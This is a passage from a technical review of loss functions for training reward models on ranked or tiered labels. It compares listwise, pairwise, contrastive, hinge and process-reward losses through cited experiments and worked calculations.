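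The RINCE experiments trained image and video models to place similar items close together. On CIFAR-100, a set of small labelled images, images of the same class formed the top tier and images of related classes formed the next. RINCE improved classification only slightly but helped more with retrieving similar images. These results are weak evidence about reward models because the experiments ranked items by similarity rather than quality.

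*Use All The Labels* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2022) develops a related approach for labels with several levels. For example, two photographs may show the same product, or only the same category of clothing. The loss gives closer matches more weight and includes a constraint that a closer match should never have a higher loss than a more distant one. *Generative Retrieval Meets Multi-Graded Relevance* (2024) applies this constraint to search results with relevance grades. For answers to one prompt, the constraint amounts to requiring higher scores in higher tiers, because all the answers share the same softmax denominator.

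Graded search data is closer to the reward-model setting. *Probabilistic Models over Ordered Partitions with Application in Learning to Rank* (Tran, Phung and Venkatesh, 2018) compares several ways of handling ties on about 473,000 documents from a Yahoo competition, each with one of five relevance grades. One of the losses is the log-in contrast with a temperature of 1, apart from a constant that does not affect training. Another is the Davidson-Luce model with every δ set to 1. The table gives NDCG for the top position, first with basic document features and then with combinations of those features.

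| Treatment of ties | Basic features | Combined features |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting program breaks them (Plackett-Luce) | 0.699 | 0.717 |
| Tied pairs left out (Bradley-Terry) | 0.690 | 0.718 |
| Ties as outcomes, in pairs (Davidson) | 0.694 | 0.713 |
| Ties as outcomes, in whole tiers (Davidson-Luce) | 0.714 | 0.712 |
| Log-in contrast for each tier | 0.714 | 0.727 |

The log-in contrast beat arbitrary tie-breaking with both sets of features, by 0.014 and 0.010. Davidson-Luce matched it with the basic features but did worse with the combined ones. The optimiser may explain part of that difference, because Tran and colleagues had to train Davidson-Luce by random sampling. They used a single train-test split, so the smaller differences could be due to chance.

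### Contrasts weighted by rating

A contrast between two sets still treats a barely acceptable answer like an excellent one. *SWEPO* (Gupta, Madhavan and colleagues, 2024) weights answers by how far their ratings lie from the average. Its loss trains policies directly, without a reward model. An answer's score is its log probability under the policy minus its log probability under a frozen reference model.

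For each prompt, SWEPO counts answers with above-average ratings as positive and all others as negative. It then minimises

L = −log [Σ_positive wᵢ exp(sᵢ) / Σ_all wⱼ exp(sⱼ)], with wᵢ = exp(α × distance from the average rating).

The average grade in our example is 1, so only a is positive. With α = 1, a and d have weights of 2.718, while b and c have weights of 1. The weights change the size of the pushes:

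| Answer | Without weights | With weights |
|---|---|---|
| a | 0.421 up | 0.261 up |
| b | 0.213 down | 0.100 down |
| c | 0.129 down | 0.061 down |
| d | 0.078 down | 0.100 down |

Training now pushes b and d down equally hard, which is an improvement. But it pushes a up less than before, although Gupta and colleagues intend the weights to give exceptional answers more influence. This is because multiplying an answer's term by w has the same effect as adding log w to its score, so the weighted loss is computed as if a's score were already one point higher. When there are several positives, the weights do direct more of the upward push to the best ones.

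Gupta and colleagues also allow weights equal to a power of the distance from the average. If the power is 1 or 2, b and c have weights of zero, so the middle tier disappears from the loss.

*ITER* (2026), which trains search tools for AI agents, weights only the negatives. Documents that were useful earlier but would now be redundant have a weight of 3.0, ordinary hard negatives 1.0, and documents whose usefulness nobody observed 0.3. These weights reflect both how bad a document is and how trustworthy its label is. With one positive and one negative, the loss becomes −log σ(Δ − log w), where Δ is the positive's score minus the negative's and w is the negative's weight, so a weight of 3.0 acts like a margin of 1.10 in the Bradley-Terry loss.

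### Minimum gaps that stop pushing

With consistent tiers, the partitioned likelihood and the nested contrasts keep rewarding wider gaps between tiers. Multiplying the example's scores by ten, for instance, reduces the partitioned loss from 1.162 to 0.007. A hinge loss instead asks for a minimum gap m and stops pushing once the scores reach it:

L = max(0, m − Δ).

Suppose m is 1 for every pair of answers from different tiers. In the example, only one of these pairs, c over d, has a gap below 1. Its gap is 0.5, and training widens it to 1. The loss is then exactly zero, and the scores stop changing.

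With three tiers, the gaps between every pair of tiers can't all be exactly 1, because the gap between the top and bottom tiers is the sum of the other two. Minimising the sum of squared errors puts neighbouring tiers 0.75 apart and the top and bottom tiers 1.5 apart, so all three gaps miss the target. If 1 is instead the minimum gap, all three pairs can satisfy it.

Xu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Yuanbao-Reranker*, used this property to train models that rank documents for a search query. Each training group contained one relevant document and three irrelevant ones from different tiers. An existing model with 8 billion parameters, the teacher, scored the candidates that a search tool had retrieved. Xu and colleagues discarded any candidate within one point of the relevant document, because it might also be relevant. From the rest, they chose

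- the highest-scoring candidate ("hard"),
- the one a quarter of the way down the list ("medium"), and
- the one halfway down ("moderate").

This produced about 2.75 million groups. The training loss combined a pointwise loss for yes-or-no relevance predictions with a hinge loss on pairs. The minimum gap for each pair was the difference between the teacher's scores, capped at 4. The hinge loss skipped pairs with nearly equal teacher scores and groups in which the teacher scored an irrelevant document higher than the relevant one.

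With the cap, the new model doesn't need to copy very large differences. The cap also makes the gaps inconsistent if they are treated as exact targets. For example, if the teacher gives three documents scores of 2, −1 and −4, the gaps are 3, 3 and 6, and the cap reduces the 6 to 4. No set of scores has gaps of exactly 3, 3 and 4, but the teacher's own scores meet all three as minimums.

Xu and colleagues compared four losses on a 0.6-billion-parameter model, using the same data and random seed. The scores are NDCG@10, multiplied by 100 and averaged over five groups of search benchmarks.

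| Loss | Average score |
|---|---|
| Pointwise only | 69.20 |
| Pointwise plus squared distance from the capped gaps | 63.94 |
| Pointwise plus hinge, relevant against irrelevant only | 69.69 |
| Pointwise plus hinge, all pairs | 70.43 |

Replacing the hinge with squared error lowered performance by 6.5 points. Xu and colleagues say this happened because the squared loss pulls scores back together when the pointwise loss has separated them by more than 4 points, and because the capped targets contradict one another. They did not try squared error without the cap, so their test does not show how much each reason matters. In the *Skywork-Reward* tests, the hinge beat squared error by only one point.

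More than half of the hinge's benefit came from comparing irrelevant documents with one another. The pointwise loss gives all three the same label, "no", so it provides no reason to rank them. Xu and colleagues checked how well the models reproduced the teacher's tiers in 1,000 groups that they had kept out of training:

| Measure | Pointwise only | With hinge on all pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant document above an irrelevant one | 99.7% | 99.7% |
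| Hard above medium | 71.6% | 90.5% |
| Medium above moderate | 58.7% | 78.1% |
| All three irrelevant documents in order | 36.4% | 69.7% |
| Average gap between hard and moderate | 1.95 | 6.29 |

The hinge loss trains the model on the teacher's preferences, so better agreement with the teacher is unsurprising. The gain on the search benchmarks is stronger evidence that the finer tiers contain useful information.

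A developer with only human grades must choose the minimum gaps by hand. Small minimums reduce the risk of requiring a difference that doesn't exist, but they also make the hinge loss stop providing a signal sooner. Adding a pointwise loss, as Xu and colleagues do, also gives the scores a common reference point across prompts, which ranking losses alone don't provide.

The table compares what each loss requires when the labels are consistent tiers:

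| Loss | Between tiers | Within a tier | Size of gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plackett-Luce with broken ties | Higher tiers first | An arbitrary order | No limit |
| InfoNCE with one positive | Best answer above all others | No order among the negatives | No limit |
| ListNet | Scores spaced like the labels | Equal scores | Equal to the label gaps |
| Partitioned likelihood | Every answer above all lower tiers | Nothing | No limit |
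| Davidson-Luce | Higher tiers first | Scores close together | No limit between tiers |
| Nested contrast that keeps higher tiers as positives | One top answer above the rest; lower tiers may be out of order | Nothing | No limit |
| RINCE, log-in | At least one answer per tier above all lower tiers | Nothing | No limit |
| RINCE, log-out, and H-InfoNCE | Every answer above all lower tiers | Nothing | No limit |
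| Rating-weighted contrast of Gupta and colleagues | At least one above-average answer above the rest | Nothing | No limit; ratings shift the balance |
| Hinge with minimum gaps | Every answer above lower tiers by the minimum | Nothing, unless finer labels exist | No push beyond the minimum |

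## Does a whole-list loss learn more than the pairs it implies?

A strict ranking of four answers implies six pairs, and those six pairs are enough to reconstruct the ranking. Rank-breaking, which splits a ranking into pairs for training, therefore keeps all the information about the order. If a reward model learns more from the same ranking with the Plackett-Luce loss than with the Bradley-Terry loss, the advantage must come from how the loss weights the comparisons.

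### How much efficiency the pairs lose

Zhu and colleagues compared the two losses mathematically. They assume that the true reward is linear, r(x, y) = θ·φ(x, y), where φ(x, y) is a fixed list of numbers describing the prompt and answer, and θ is the list of weights to be learned. This is like training only the last layer of a reward model. They also assume that raters' rankings of K answers to each prompt follow the Plackett-Luce model.

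Under these assumptions, the estimates from both losses converge to the true weights as the number of rankings n grows, with error shrinking in proportion to 1/√n. This supports rank-breaking, which OpenAI used for InstructGPT. But the joint loss has lower asymptotic variance, so with enough data its estimates vary less around the true weights.

The K(K − 1)/2 pairs from one ranking aren't independent. If a beats b and b beats d, then a must beat d, so the third pair adds no information, but the split loss still counts it as a separate judgement. The Plackett-Luce loss uses the actual probability of the whole ranking, and by standard statistical theory, maximising the correct probability gives the lowest asymptotic variance.

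The advantage is easy to calculate if all the answers are equally good. Fisher information measures how much a judgement narrows down the scores, and choosing the best of m equally good answers provides 1 − 1/m units of it. A single comparison provides 1/2. Ranking four answers means choosing from four, then three, then two, which provides 3/4 + 2/3 + 1/2 = 1.92 units, the same as 3.83 independent comparisons between random pairs of the four. With the split loss, a ranking of K answers provides as much information as 3K(K − 1)/(2(K + 1)) such comparisons, or 3.6 when K is 4.

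| Answers ranked | Pairs implied | Worth with the joint loss | Worth with the split loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 3 | 2.33 | 2.25 |
| 4 | 6 | 3.83 | 3.60 |
| 5 | 10 | 5.43 | 5.00 |
| 9 | 36 | 12.34 | 10.80 |

Most of the benefit comes from the labels rather than the choice of loss. With the split loss, a ranking of four is worth 3.6 times as much as a comparison of two, and switching to the joint loss adds only another 6%. For very long lists, the switch would add as much as a third. The exact figures change when the answers differ in quality.

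The joint loss gets its extra efficiency by putting more weight on the bottom of the list, although supporters of listwise losses usually want more weight on the top. With four equal scores, the split loss pushes the answers by 1.5, 0.5, −0.5 and −1.5, from first place to last. The joint loss pushes them by 0.75, 0.42, −0.08 and −1.08, so the step between the last two places is three times as large as the step between the first two. This is correct if the Plackett-Luce model holds, because its Gumbel noise has a long upper tail, so a mediocre answer can come first by luck but a good answer rarely comes last.

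The calculation also matters for datasets with lists of different lengths. If a developer adds up all the pairwise losses, a ranking of ten answers counts 45 times as much as a single comparison, although it is worth only about 12 comparisons. Averaging over each prompt's pairs gives the ranking too little weight, because it then counts the same as a single comparison. For a list of K equally good answers, dividing the sum by (K + 1)/3 gives the right weight, while the joint loss needs no correction.

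Zhu and colleagues checked their result by simulation, using three randomly generated features, rankings of four or nine answers, and 10 to 500 samples. Both estimates improved with more data. The joint loss gave the smaller error, and the difference was larger with nine answers.

The theory is less clear about small datasets. Zhu and colleagues' guarantee for the joint loss gets worse as rankings get longer, while their guarantee for the split loss does not, but they suspect that the difference comes from a loose proof. *Beyond Pairwise Feedback* (Katkuri, Kawada and Wachs, 2026) reports that Lee, Yi and Oh (2025) later proved that longer rankings improve efficiency under the Plackett-Luce model, provided the learner selects informative items to rank. But Lee, Yi and Oh found that rank-breaking took less computation and performed better in practice on the same rankings.

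### Where real labels depart from the theory

The joint loss relies on the entire Plackett-Luce model, while the split loss relies only on its pair probabilities. Suppose raters rank from the bottom up, each time choosing the worst remaining answer with probability proportional to exp(−s). Every pair still follows the Bradley-Terry model with the same scores, so the split loss still converges to them. But the full rankings follow a different distribution. In the four-answer example, the order a, b, c, d has a probability of 0.189 instead of 0.183. The joint loss then fits the wrong model and may not converge to the true scores, even with unlimited data.

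Quality tiers fit the theory even less well. The theory treats a ranking as repeated choices from a shrinking list, but a rater who assigns tiers may grade answers one at a time. Zhu and colleagues' result covers only complete rankings without ties. The advantage they find for the joint loss comes from averaging out noise across many rankings, whereas a single set of grades has no contradictions to average out. With such labels, both losses keep widening the score gaps, which Zhu and colleagues rule out by limiting the size of θ.

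Another theoretical argument for the listwise model concerns nearly certain preferences. Xu and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Strong Preferences Affect the Robustness of Preference Models and Value Alignment*, studied how far a small error in one preference can change another. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the probability that i beats j can be calculated from how often each beats a third answer, k. In their example, i beats k 99% of the time and k beats j 2% of the time, which implies that i beats j 67% of the time. If a model learns 98.01% instead of 99% for i over k, the implied figure falls to 50%. If it learns 99.99%, the implied figure rises to 99.5% by their formula, although they print 96%.

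This happens because the logistic function is nearly flat at its ends, where a large change in the score gap barely changes the probability. The gap between i and k is 3.9 when i wins 98.01% of the time and 9.2 when it wins 99.99%. Consistent tiered labels encourage gaps this large.

Xu and Kankanhalli also proved that the Plackett-Luce model is less sensitive in this way when it ranks more than two answers. Their result is about predicted probabilities, but an error in a score harms best-of-N selection equally whichever formula turns scores into probabilities. The result therefore doesn't show that a reward model trained with a joint loss would choose better answers.

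More accurate weights don't guarantee a better policy either. Zhu and colleagues constructed a problem with four possible answers where choosing the one with the highest estimated reward earns, on average, at least 0.1 less than the best possible reward, however much data there is. This happens because answers that the data rarely cover can score far too high by chance. Lowering the estimates for such answers fixes this, but changing from a split to a joint loss doesn't.

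### The same rankings, two losses

Katkuri and colleagues ran the most direct comparison. A simulated robot arm had to open a drawer, close a door or press a button. During training, GPT-5.6 Luna, a model that can read images, ranked sets of three, four or five pictures by how close the robot was to finishing the task. One reward model learned from the rankings with the Plackett-Luce loss, and another from all the pairs they implied. The researchers then used each reward model to train the robot's policy.

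The robot collected new experience over 182 rounds, with four rankings per round. Katkuri and colleagues repeated every run with five random seeds and tested each final policy in 20 attempts. The table shows the average success rate.

| Pictures ranked | Drawer, joint | Drawer, split | Door, joint | Door, split | Button, joint | Button, split |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 74 | 83 | 40 | 44 | 22 | 36 |
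| 4 | 86 | 84 | 48 | 52 | 41 | 45 |
| 5 | 81 | 89 | 54 | 47 | 26 | 7 |

The split loss did better in six of the nine comparisons and averaged 54.1% overall, compared with 52.4% for the joint loss. The joint loss had the largest single win, on the button task with five pictures. The p-value for that difference is 0.045, or 0.405 after correcting for the nine comparisons. Katkuri and colleagues treat the win as a sign that the joint loss may help with longer rankings. The drawer task results don't support this, because the split loss led by eight points there with five pictures.

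These results can't rule out a modest benefit from the joint loss, because success rates varied so much between seeds. On the door task with five pictures, the split loss succeeded in 10%, 25%, 100%, 100% and 0% of attempts across the five seeds. If the joint loss's advantage is equivalent to 4% to 9% more data, as the calculation for equally good answers suggests, five seeds are far too few to detect it.

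A smaller test on the drawer task, with one ranking of three pictures per round instead of four, was just as inconclusive. The joint loss averaged 49% and the split loss 55%, and each failed completely with at least one seed.

### Ranked lists with an invented spacing

Choi, Jung and colleagues (2024), in *Listwise Reward Estimation for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, also trained reward models with both kinds of loss on the same lists. Their method, LiRE, builds a ranked list from ordinary comparisons. An annotator compares a new clip of a robot's movements with one in the middle of the list, then with one in the middle of the upper or lower half, and so on until they find the new clip's place. Clips judged equal share a rank, so the lists resemble quality tiers. They have about nine ranks on average.

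They trained most of their reward models on all the pairs in a list, with a target of 0.5 for ties. For comparison, they also trained with ListNet on ten clips at a time. ListNet needs numerical labels, so they gave the ranks evenly spaced values. The scores below are the success rates, in percent, of policies trained with each reward model.

| | 500 comparisons, ListNet | 500 comparisons, pairs | 1,000 comparisons, ListNet | 1,000 comparisons, pairs |
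|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of eight tasks | 67.0 | 74.8 | 70.1 | 82.9 |
| Pressing a button past a wall | 17.7 | 79.1 | 23.9 | 81.5 |
| Sweeping | 99.5 | 77.5 | 99.1 | 75.9 |
| Average without the wall task | 74.0 | 74.2 | 76.7 | 83.1 |

With 500 comparisons, a single task accounts for almost the entire difference. The pairwise loss won on five of the eight tasks and ListNet on three. With 1,000 comparisons, the pairwise advantage is broader. The pairwise loss won on six tasks and led by more than six points even without the wall task.

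Choi and colleagues describe the pairwise loss as more stable, and across tasks it was, since it never failed as badly as ListNet did on the wall task. But with 500 comparisons, ListNet's results varied less between repeated runs on six of the eight tasks.

This experiment is a reason for caution about ListNet, but it gives little evidence about Plackett-Luce. ListNet trains the model to reproduce the gaps between labels, while the pairwise loss uses only their order. Here those gaps were invented, as they often are with numbered quality tiers.

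### Ranking the steps of a solution

The strongest results for a listwise loss come from process reward models, which score each step of a solution instead of the complete answer. Li and Li (2024), in *Process Reward Model with Q-value Rankings*, define a step's Q-value as the log-odds that a solution continuing from that step will reach the correct final answer. Under the assumption that a good solver usually continues correct work correctly and seldom recovers from an error, they prove that

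- each correct step has a higher Q-value than the correct steps before it,
- each wrong step has a lower Q-value than the wrong steps before it, and
- a large gap separates the correct steps from the wrong ones.

As a check, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct continued 256 partly finished solutions 32 times from each step. The success rate was generally above 50% after correct steps and below 15% after wrong ones.

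The Plackett-Luce loss can express this order, but not the size of the gap. Li and Li therefore add a margin, ζ. Let Q_t be the model's score for the t-th correct step, with an artificial starting step fixed at Q₀ = 0. With |C| correct steps and a set W of wrong ones, the loss is

L = −(1/|C|) Σₜ log [exp(Q_t) / (Σ_{q ≤ t} exp(Q_q) + Σ_{w∈W} exp(Q_w + ζ))].

The loss compares each correct step with all earlier correct steps and every wrong step. The margin raises the wrong steps' scores in this comparison, so training has to lower the model's scores for those steps further before the loss becomes small.

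Suppose two correct steps score 1 and 2, and two wrong steps score −1 and −2, so the order is already right. Without a margin, the loss is 0.65 and the total gradient pushing the wrong steps' scores down is 0.25. With a margin of 4, the loss is 3.72 and that gradient is 1.28, about five times as large.

The version of the loss closest to Li and Li's theorem also ranks the wrong steps among themselves. They trained both versions with different margins and used each model to pick the best of 128 solutions to each problem from MATH500, a set of 500 competition-style questions. The table shows accuracy averaged over solutions from three language models.

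| Margin | Wrong steps also ranked | Wrong steps not ranked |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 32.2 | 37.0 |
| 2 | 39.5 | 43.9 |
| 4 | 40.3 | 43.4 |
| 8 | 35.2 | 43.1 |
| 16 | 38.3 | 37.7 |

Adding a margin between 2 and 8 raised accuracy by six to seven points in the version that doesn't rank wrong steps. Li and Li suggest that a margin of zero doesn't separate correct steps from wrong ones clearly enough, and that a very large margin obscures the order among the correct steps.

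The paper attributes the poor results in the first column to its training labels, which come from an automatic procedure that looks for the first error and then marks every later step as wrong without checking it. The formula for this version could also explain the results. As printed, it rewards later wrong steps for scoring higher than earlier ones, the reverse of what the theorem requires. If the code followed the formula, performance would have suffered even with perfect labels.

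The later wrong steps contributed little. When Li and Li kept only the first wrong step of each solution and used a margin of 4, average accuracy was 43.1%, almost the same as with all the wrong steps.

Li and Li then compared their preferred loss with two pointwise losses that treat each step as a separate yes-or-no question. GSM-Plus is a harder version of a set of school math problems.

| Training loss | MATH500, best of 128 | GSM-Plus, best of 128 |
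|---|---|---|
| Squared error | 36.8 | 62.8 |
| Binary cross-entropy | 39.6 | 64.9 |
| Ranking loss, margin 4 | 43.8 | 67.6 |

The ranking loss leads by about three to four points on average. Li and Li highlight a gain of 11.6 points over cross-entropy, but that result is for one of the three language models, with the margin set to 2. At the same margin, the ranking loss did slightly worse than cross-entropy on MATH500 solutions from the other two models.

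The margin seems to matter more than the listwise form of the loss. Without the margin, the ranking loss scored 37.0, below cross-entropy's 39.6, although Li and Li used slightly less data for the margin tests. They compared the ranking loss only with pointwise losses, so a pairwise loss with the same margin might have done just as well.

### A repeat with different results

In *The Bidirectional Process Reward Model*, Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2025) trained with the same three losses on the same collection of solutions. They mainly wanted to test a model that reads the steps backwards as well as forwards, because later steps can reveal an earlier mistake. Their results also provide a broader comparison of the losses, across three base models of 1 to 7 billion parameters.

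The first two columns of figures in the table below show the accuracy of best-of-N selection, averaged over N from 8 to 128. The last column shows how well a model with 1.5 billion parameters located the first error in a solution, measured by the F1 score, which is high only if the model both finds errors and recognises flawless solutions.

| Reading direction and loss | MATH500 | GSM-Plus | Finding the first error |
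|---|---|---|---|
| Forwards, cross-entropy | 29.7 | 53.8 | 28.7 |
| Forwards, squared error | 32.2 | 56.4 | 21.3 |
| Forwards, ranking loss | 32.2 | 56.8 | 23.8 |
| Both ways, cross-entropy | 35.0 | 58.4 | 36.4 |
| Both ways, squared error | 36.0 | 59.4 | 23.4 |
| Both ways, ranking loss | 35.4 | 59.7 | 30.9 |

Squared error did about as well as the ranking loss for choosing solutions, but in Li and Li's tests it scored seven points lower on MATH500. Reading in both directions raised every average and left the three losses within about one point of each other.

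Cross-entropy was clearly best on average at finding errors. Finding the first error requires a cutoff between correct and incorrect steps, while choosing a solution requires only a comparison. Cross-entropy trains the model to classify each step as correct or incorrect, which may explain its lead. The ranking loss fixes the starting score at zero, which gives it some absolute reference, but most of its signal is relative.

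The two papers also report different absolute performance. With the same margin, apparently the same 7-billion-parameter base model and the same test solutions from one language model, the ranking loss averaged 40.8% on MATH500 in Li and Li's paper and 32.2% in Zhang and colleagues'. Cross-entropy showed a similar gap, averaging 38.5% in the first paper and 31.6% in the second. Differences in training set-up therefore had a larger effect than the choice between these losses.

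### More labels or a better loss?

Much of the practical argument for ranking several answers is that rankings are richer labels. In *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences*, a 2019 study using a driving simulator and a simulated lunar lander, a reward model learned faster from rankings of three or five options than from plain preferences among the same options. Rankings of three did as well as preferences among five. The rankings gave the model more information about each set of options, so the experiment supports asking for rankings but doesn't show that a joint loss uses them better.

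Choi and colleagues' main experiment separates the effect of the loss from the effect of the pairs more clearly, because it uses a pairwise loss throughout. Policies succeeded 53.7% of the time on average when 500 comparisons were used on unrelated pairs of clips, and 74.8% when the same number were used to build ranked lists. Each comparison in a list implied about 11 pairs, since placing a clip third from the top also implies that it is better than every clip below it.

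These figures come from an unusual pairwise loss, which sets the probability that one clip beats another to r₁/(r₁ + r₂), where r₁ and r₂ are positive scores. With the standard Bradley-Terry formula, which uses the exponentials of the scores, ranked lists raised the average only from 40.4% to 45.9% after 300 passes through the data, but the reward models had not finished learning by then. When Choi and colleagues trained for 5,000 passes, the average was 56.7% with unrelated pairs and 74.6% with lists.

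The labels in these tests came from the true reward, so they were perfectly consistent. In a small test with human labels, one of the researchers made 200 comparisons for each method. With the standard formula, the success rate on a button-pressing task was 38% with unrelated pairs and 78% with ranked lists.

The choice of items to rank can matter even more. Katkuri and colleagues' main experiments drew pictures at random, so a ranking might contain several that looked almost identical. In a follow-up on the drawer task, they instead chose pictures from different stages. With one ranking of three pictures per round, the Plackett-Luce loss gave a 93% success rate, compared with 27% for random pictures on the same three seeds. This difference was much larger than any they got by changing the loss.

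Related work on language models doesn't show whether a whole-list loss learns more than the pairs it implies. A listwise judge, such as the one in *RewardAnything*, differs from a pairwise judge in the input it receives as well as in how it learns. Bailleux and colleagues compared a pairwise loss, RankNet, with a listwise one, ListNet, on graded explanations, but those losses also differ in how far they spread the scores.

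In *LiPO*, Liu, Qin and colleagues tested several families of losses for training a language model directly on ranked answers, without a reward model. Their preferred method used LambdaLoss and beat several versions of DPO. LambdaLoss is a weighted sum over pairs, so its success suggests that a developer can use information about the list without giving up pairwise comparisons.

A reward model for language has to handle many different prompts, and labels used on a fifth or ninth answer to one prompt aren't available for a new one. This drawback of longer lists doesn't appear in the robot experiments, because all the clips in a robot's list show the same task and every comparison helps with that task. The calculation for equally good answers measures how much a ranking reveals about those answers, but not whether the model would learn more if raters put the same effort into other prompts.

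## Do single-answer losses squeeze the scores together?

A reward model's scores are compressed if answers of very different quality get almost the same score. The answers can still be ranked correctly, so compression need not harm best-of-N selection. But in reinforcement learning, it leaves only tiny differences in reward between good and bad answers. Bailleux and colleagues argue that squared-error regression and training on binary preferences both compress scores, and that ranking losses over graded candidate sets largely avoid this.

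### Five explanations for each question

Their experiment is the most direct test with tiered labels. It uses the sets described earlier, each with one human-written and four templated explanations. The task is natural language inference, in which a model decides whether one sentence implies a second, contradicts it or does neither. The reward model scores explanations of the correct decision. The main dataset, e-SNLI, supplied 50,000 human-written explanations for the top tier, "gold". The lower tiers are "good", "fair", "poor" and "nonsense".

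An explanation's label starts as a random number from its tier's range, and a scoring program then adjusts it. Naming the correct decision adds 0.05 and a word such as "because" adds 0.03, while a gold or good explanation with fewer than 15 words loses 0.10. Because neighbouring ranges overlap, a lower-tier explanation sometimes gets a higher label than a higher-tier one. In three smaller datasets that the researchers labelled this way, 54% to 78% of candidate sets contained at least one such reversal.

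Bailleux and colleagues trained seven language models as reward models, from BERT-base with 110 million parameters to three models with 7 billion. They compared the losses on two of the small ones, RoBERTa-base and DeBERTa-v3. The table shows the results for DeBERTa-v3. RankNet is the Bradley-Terry loss summed over all the pairs in a set.

| Loss | NDCG@5 | Spearman | Standard deviation of scores | Range of scores | Separation ratio |
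|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error | 0.789 | 0.512 | 0.043 | 0.094 | 0.089 |
| RankNet | 0.856 | 0.682 | 0.164 | 0.428 | 0.341 |
| ApproxNDCG | 0.874 | 0.721 | 0.251 | 0.612 | 0.523 |
| ListNet | 0.912 | 0.798 | 0.407 | 0.889 | 0.847 |

In one of their examples, five explanations address why "A man is playing guitar on stage" implies "A musician is performing". A model trained with squared error scored them 0.51, 0.51, 0.50, 0.49 and 0.48, so the nonsensical explanation about penguins scored only 0.03 below the human explanation. A ListNet model scored them 0.91, 0.71, 0.52, 0.32 and 0.13.

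### How far should squared error shrink the scores?

Bailleux and colleagues blame the loss, which they say produces cautious estimates. The paper doesn't test this explanation, but it can be tested with the published figures.

Squared error does shrink scores to some extent, because a model that can't tell two answers apart does best by predicting their average grade. The right amount of shrinkage is easy to calculate. Suppose the scores s and the grades g have the same average, and we multiply each score's distance from that average by c. The mean squared error is then

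Var(g) − 2c·Cov(s, g) + c²·Var(s),

which is lowest at c = Cov(s, g)/Var(s). If training has already found the best scale, stretching the scores can't help, so c = 1 and Cov(s, g) = Var(s). Dividing both sides by the two standard deviations gives

correlation(s, g) = SD(s)/SD(g).

The right-hand side is the separation ratio, so a well-fitted squared-error model should have a separation ratio equal to its correlation with the labels. If the model predicts the labels perfectly, its scores are not compressed.

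The squared-error model's Spearman correlation was 0.512, and the Pearson correlation is usually similar, so its separation ratio should have been about 0.5. It was 0.089. Stretching the scores by a factor of 5.8 would have reduced the squared error from about 92% of the labels' variance to 74%. The last layer can stretch the scores by enlarging its weights, so training should have produced this improvement.

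The templates make such a low ratio even harder to explain. Each lower tier has its own stock phrases, and a model that recognised them could predict the middle of the tier's range. A model that did this would have a separation ratio of about 0.93, because the random draws within the ranges account for only 14% of the labels' variance.

The training loss doesn't fit the separation ratio either. Labels drawn from the stated ranges have a variance of about 0.073. With a separation ratio of 0.089, the squared error can't fall below 0.061, yet Bailleux and colleagues report a final training loss of 0.034. A loss that low requires a ratio of at least 0.32 on the training data. Either the scores were much less separated on new data, or the two figures come from different calculations.

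The paper also illustrates compression with labels of 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0 and predictions from 0.52 down to 0.48. Minimising squared error can't lead to those predictions, because their mean squared error is 4.2, whereas predicting 2 for every answer would give 2.0.

All this suggests that the squared-error model was poorly fitted, and that squared error doesn't generally compress scores this much. Bailleux and colleagues used the same training settings in all their experiments, and the squared-error model learned most slowly, taking 48 passes through the data to reach its best result, compared with 32 for ListNet. Settings chosen for squared error might have produced a very different ratio.

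ListNet should shrink scores too. When a model trained with it is uncertain, the model learns the average of the target shares, which for labels between 0 and 1 has nearly the same effect as averaging the grades. ListNet's separation ratio of 0.847 is close to its correlation of 0.798. The two losses should produce similar spreads on this data, but their ratios differ by a factor of almost ten.

Single-answer training can spread scores further apart. In *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences*, adding tier labels moved the ratings of excellent and poor answers further towards the ends of the scale.

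### A separation ratio has no common meaning across losses

A separation ratio near 1 is a sensible target for squared error and ListNet, because both use the spacing of the labels. RankNet uses only their order. The gap it learns between two tiers depends on how often the higher tier gets the higher label, which follows from the ranges in this experiment, leaving aside the small adjustments:

| Neighbouring tiers | Higher tier has the higher label | Bradley-Terry score gap |
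|---|---|---|
| Gold and good | 89% | 2.1 |
| Good and fair | 86% | 1.8 |
| Fair and poor | 88% | 1.9 |
| Poor and nonsense | 83% | 1.6 |

Tiers further apart don't overlap, so comparisons between them push their scores even further apart. A RankNet model that recognised every tier should therefore spread its scores over more than 7 points, although the labels span at most 1. Its separation ratio would be close to 10 or higher, even if it ordered the tiers correctly.

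The reported ratio of 0.341 is far below this, and it conflicts with RankNet's training loss of 0.110. If no score gap exceeds 0.428, the average loss per pair can't fall below 0.50. A loss of 0.110 requires an average gap of at least 2.1. ListNet's reported training loss of 0.132 also conflicts with the paper's formula, which can't give a loss below about 1.49 with five labels between 0 and 1. The code may rescale the labels or the scores in a way the formulas omit, in which case the separation ratio partly measures the rescaling.

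The ratio's denominator is doubtful too. Bailleux and colleagues report a standard deviation of 0.481 for the true scores. The standard deviation of numbers between 0 and 1 can't exceed 0.5, and it reaches 0.5 only if half of them are 0 and half are 1. The five stated ranges imply a value of about 0.27, which would make the separation ratios about 0.16 for squared error, 0.61 for RankNet, 0.93 for ApproxNDCG and 1.50 for ListNet. Squared error would still compress the scores far too much, but ApproxNDCG would match the labels' spread best and ListNet would exceed it by half.

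A standard deviation over the whole dataset also mixes differences between answers with differences between prompts, and ranking losses don't constrain the differences between prompts. Suppose two prompts each have the four answers from our example, with the same grades, and the model scores every answer to the second prompt 3 points higher. The separation ratio rises from 1.05 to 2.37, although the model is no better at telling good answers from bad ones.

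*Rubric-Calibrated Preferences* (Reimers, 2026) measured the same problem in document search. Language models compared the documents found for each query, which gave a good order within the query but no common scale across queries. Reimers then added yes-or-no criteria shared by all queries to put the scores on one scale. This raised the correlation between a query's average score and its average human grade from 0.538 to 0.795. Before the correction, much of the difference between queries' average scores had little to do with quality.

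Errors of scale are fairly easy to correct after training. In *Beyond Ranking*, Lin (2026) examined Jev, a commercial model that takes a question and a text and returns a probability for each level of relevance. Its scores were too extreme, the opposite of compression. On a 2021 search test, human assessors had judged only 66% of the question-document pairs that Jev scored above 0.9 to be relevant. Lin fitted a two-parameter correction to 2,257 labelled pairs from the 2019 test. It removed much of the error and also worked on the 2021 data.

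A single multiplication could likewise give the squared-error scores the same standard deviation as ListNet's. It would leave their order unchanged.

### ListNet still gets the order right more often

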